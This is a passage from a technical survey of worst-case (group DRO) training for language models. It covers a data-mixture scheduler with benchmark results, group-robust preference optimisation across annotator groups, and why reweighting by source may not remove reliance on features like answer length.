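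The proposed scheduler therefore scores each subject $d$ by how far its smoothed loss $\ell_d$ has risen above its lowest value so far, $\ell_d^*$. The score is $\log(\ell_d/\ell_d^*)$, up to a cap. Suppose the losses in mathematics and code both start at 0.10. Mathematics falls to 0.02 and then rises to 0.03, while code falls steadily to 0.08. Mathematics scores 0.41 and code scores zero, so mathematics gets the extra protection, even though its loss is 30% of its starting level and code's is 80%.

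The scheduler also limits the effect of spikes and ignores differences small enough to be noise. It starts with a basic allocation that favours subjects where the model has much left to learn and is improving quickly, then applies the worst-case adjustment. The table compares it with a fixed mixture, plain group DRO and Open-MOPD, an earlier method that balances the subjects by their remaining gaps. Scores are averages over three runs.

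| Benchmark | Fixed mixture | Plain group DRO | Open-MOPD | New scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 23.25% | 23.85% | 24.64% | 26.72% |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 23.30% | 24.69% | 24.70% | 26.09% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 21.42% | 23.37% | 22.46% | 23.79% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 21.30% | 22.07% | 22.31% | 23.01% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 72.41% | 73.97% | 74.26% | 74.74% |
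| IFBench (instructions) | 21.03% | 23.42% | 23.72% | 23.08% |

Even plain group DRO beats the fixed mixture on every benchmark. But the new scheduler's lead seems to come more from how it handles noise than from its worst-case adjustment. Removing the worst-case adjustment lowered AIME24 to 26.20% and raised IFEval to 75.74%, while removing the noise threshold lowered AIME24 to 25.47%. These variants had only one run each, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

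### Groups of people

Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the ones people chose. If most annotators come from one group, average training mainly learns that group's taste. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, treat each group of annotators as a domain and minimise the largest group loss. They build on direct preference optimisation, where the loss for a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ is

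$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for an answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability before preference training, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the chosen one.

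Suppose 90% of annotators belong to a group that always prefers answer A, and the rest always prefer B. A model that can't tell the groups apart minimises its average loss by predicting a 90% chance that A is preferred. The loss is then 0.11 for the majority and 2.30 for the minority. Worst-group training instead leads the model to predict 50%, with a loss of 0.69 for both groups. But Ramesh and colleagues add the group's identity to the prompt, so one model can give each group the answer it prefers. Fitting one group's preferences then conflicts less with fitting the other's, and worst-group training matters mainly when one group has little data or preferences that are hard to learn.

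One study reports that fine-tuning language models with a worst-case objective on opinion data from different groups around the world gave better results for the worst-off groups and smaller gaps between groups than non-robust training. It also acknowledges that this objective can be too cautious and lower average performance. Because the objective uses raw loss, a group whose members split evenly on every question can dominate training, even though there is nothing to learn from that group.

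A later method avoids this by comparing the model with specialists, which are models trained for one task each. According to Xu and colleagues, Corrado and co-authors (2025) prioritise preference tasks on which a general model lags behind these specialists. This resembles DoReMi's excess loss, but the baseline comes from specialists instead of one shared model.

### Known domains and unstable features

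Almost all these experiments measure how well a model performs on domains or skills its developers already had in mind. They report perplexity on held-out text from the training sources, accuracy on standard tasks, or loss for known groups of annotators. None of them plants an unstable feature and reverses it at test time, as the coloured-digit experiments do, so they don't show whether worst-domain training makes language models rely less on such features.

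Two of the tests go somewhat beyond the training domains. The topic-based method did better than ordinary training on hotel reviews. On IFBench, which uses 58 kinds of instruction absent from the distillation prompts, the new scheduler came fourth of seven methods, though it beat the fixed mixture by two points. It came first on every other benchmark in the distillation study. Neither test isolates a feature whose meaning changes.

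The earlier theory gives little reason to expect that weighting text by source would remove an unstable feature. Suppose annotators in every group tend to choose the longer of two answers because, in the training data, it is usually more complete. Length then predicts the choice in every mixture of the groups, so training for the worst group encourages the model to use length, just as group DRO encouraged the use of the thermometer. The model will still favour longer answers if users later encounter ones whose extra length is only padding. Reweighting could make length useless only if the groups were defined differently, for instance by separating the pairs where people chose the longer answer from those where they chose the shorter one.
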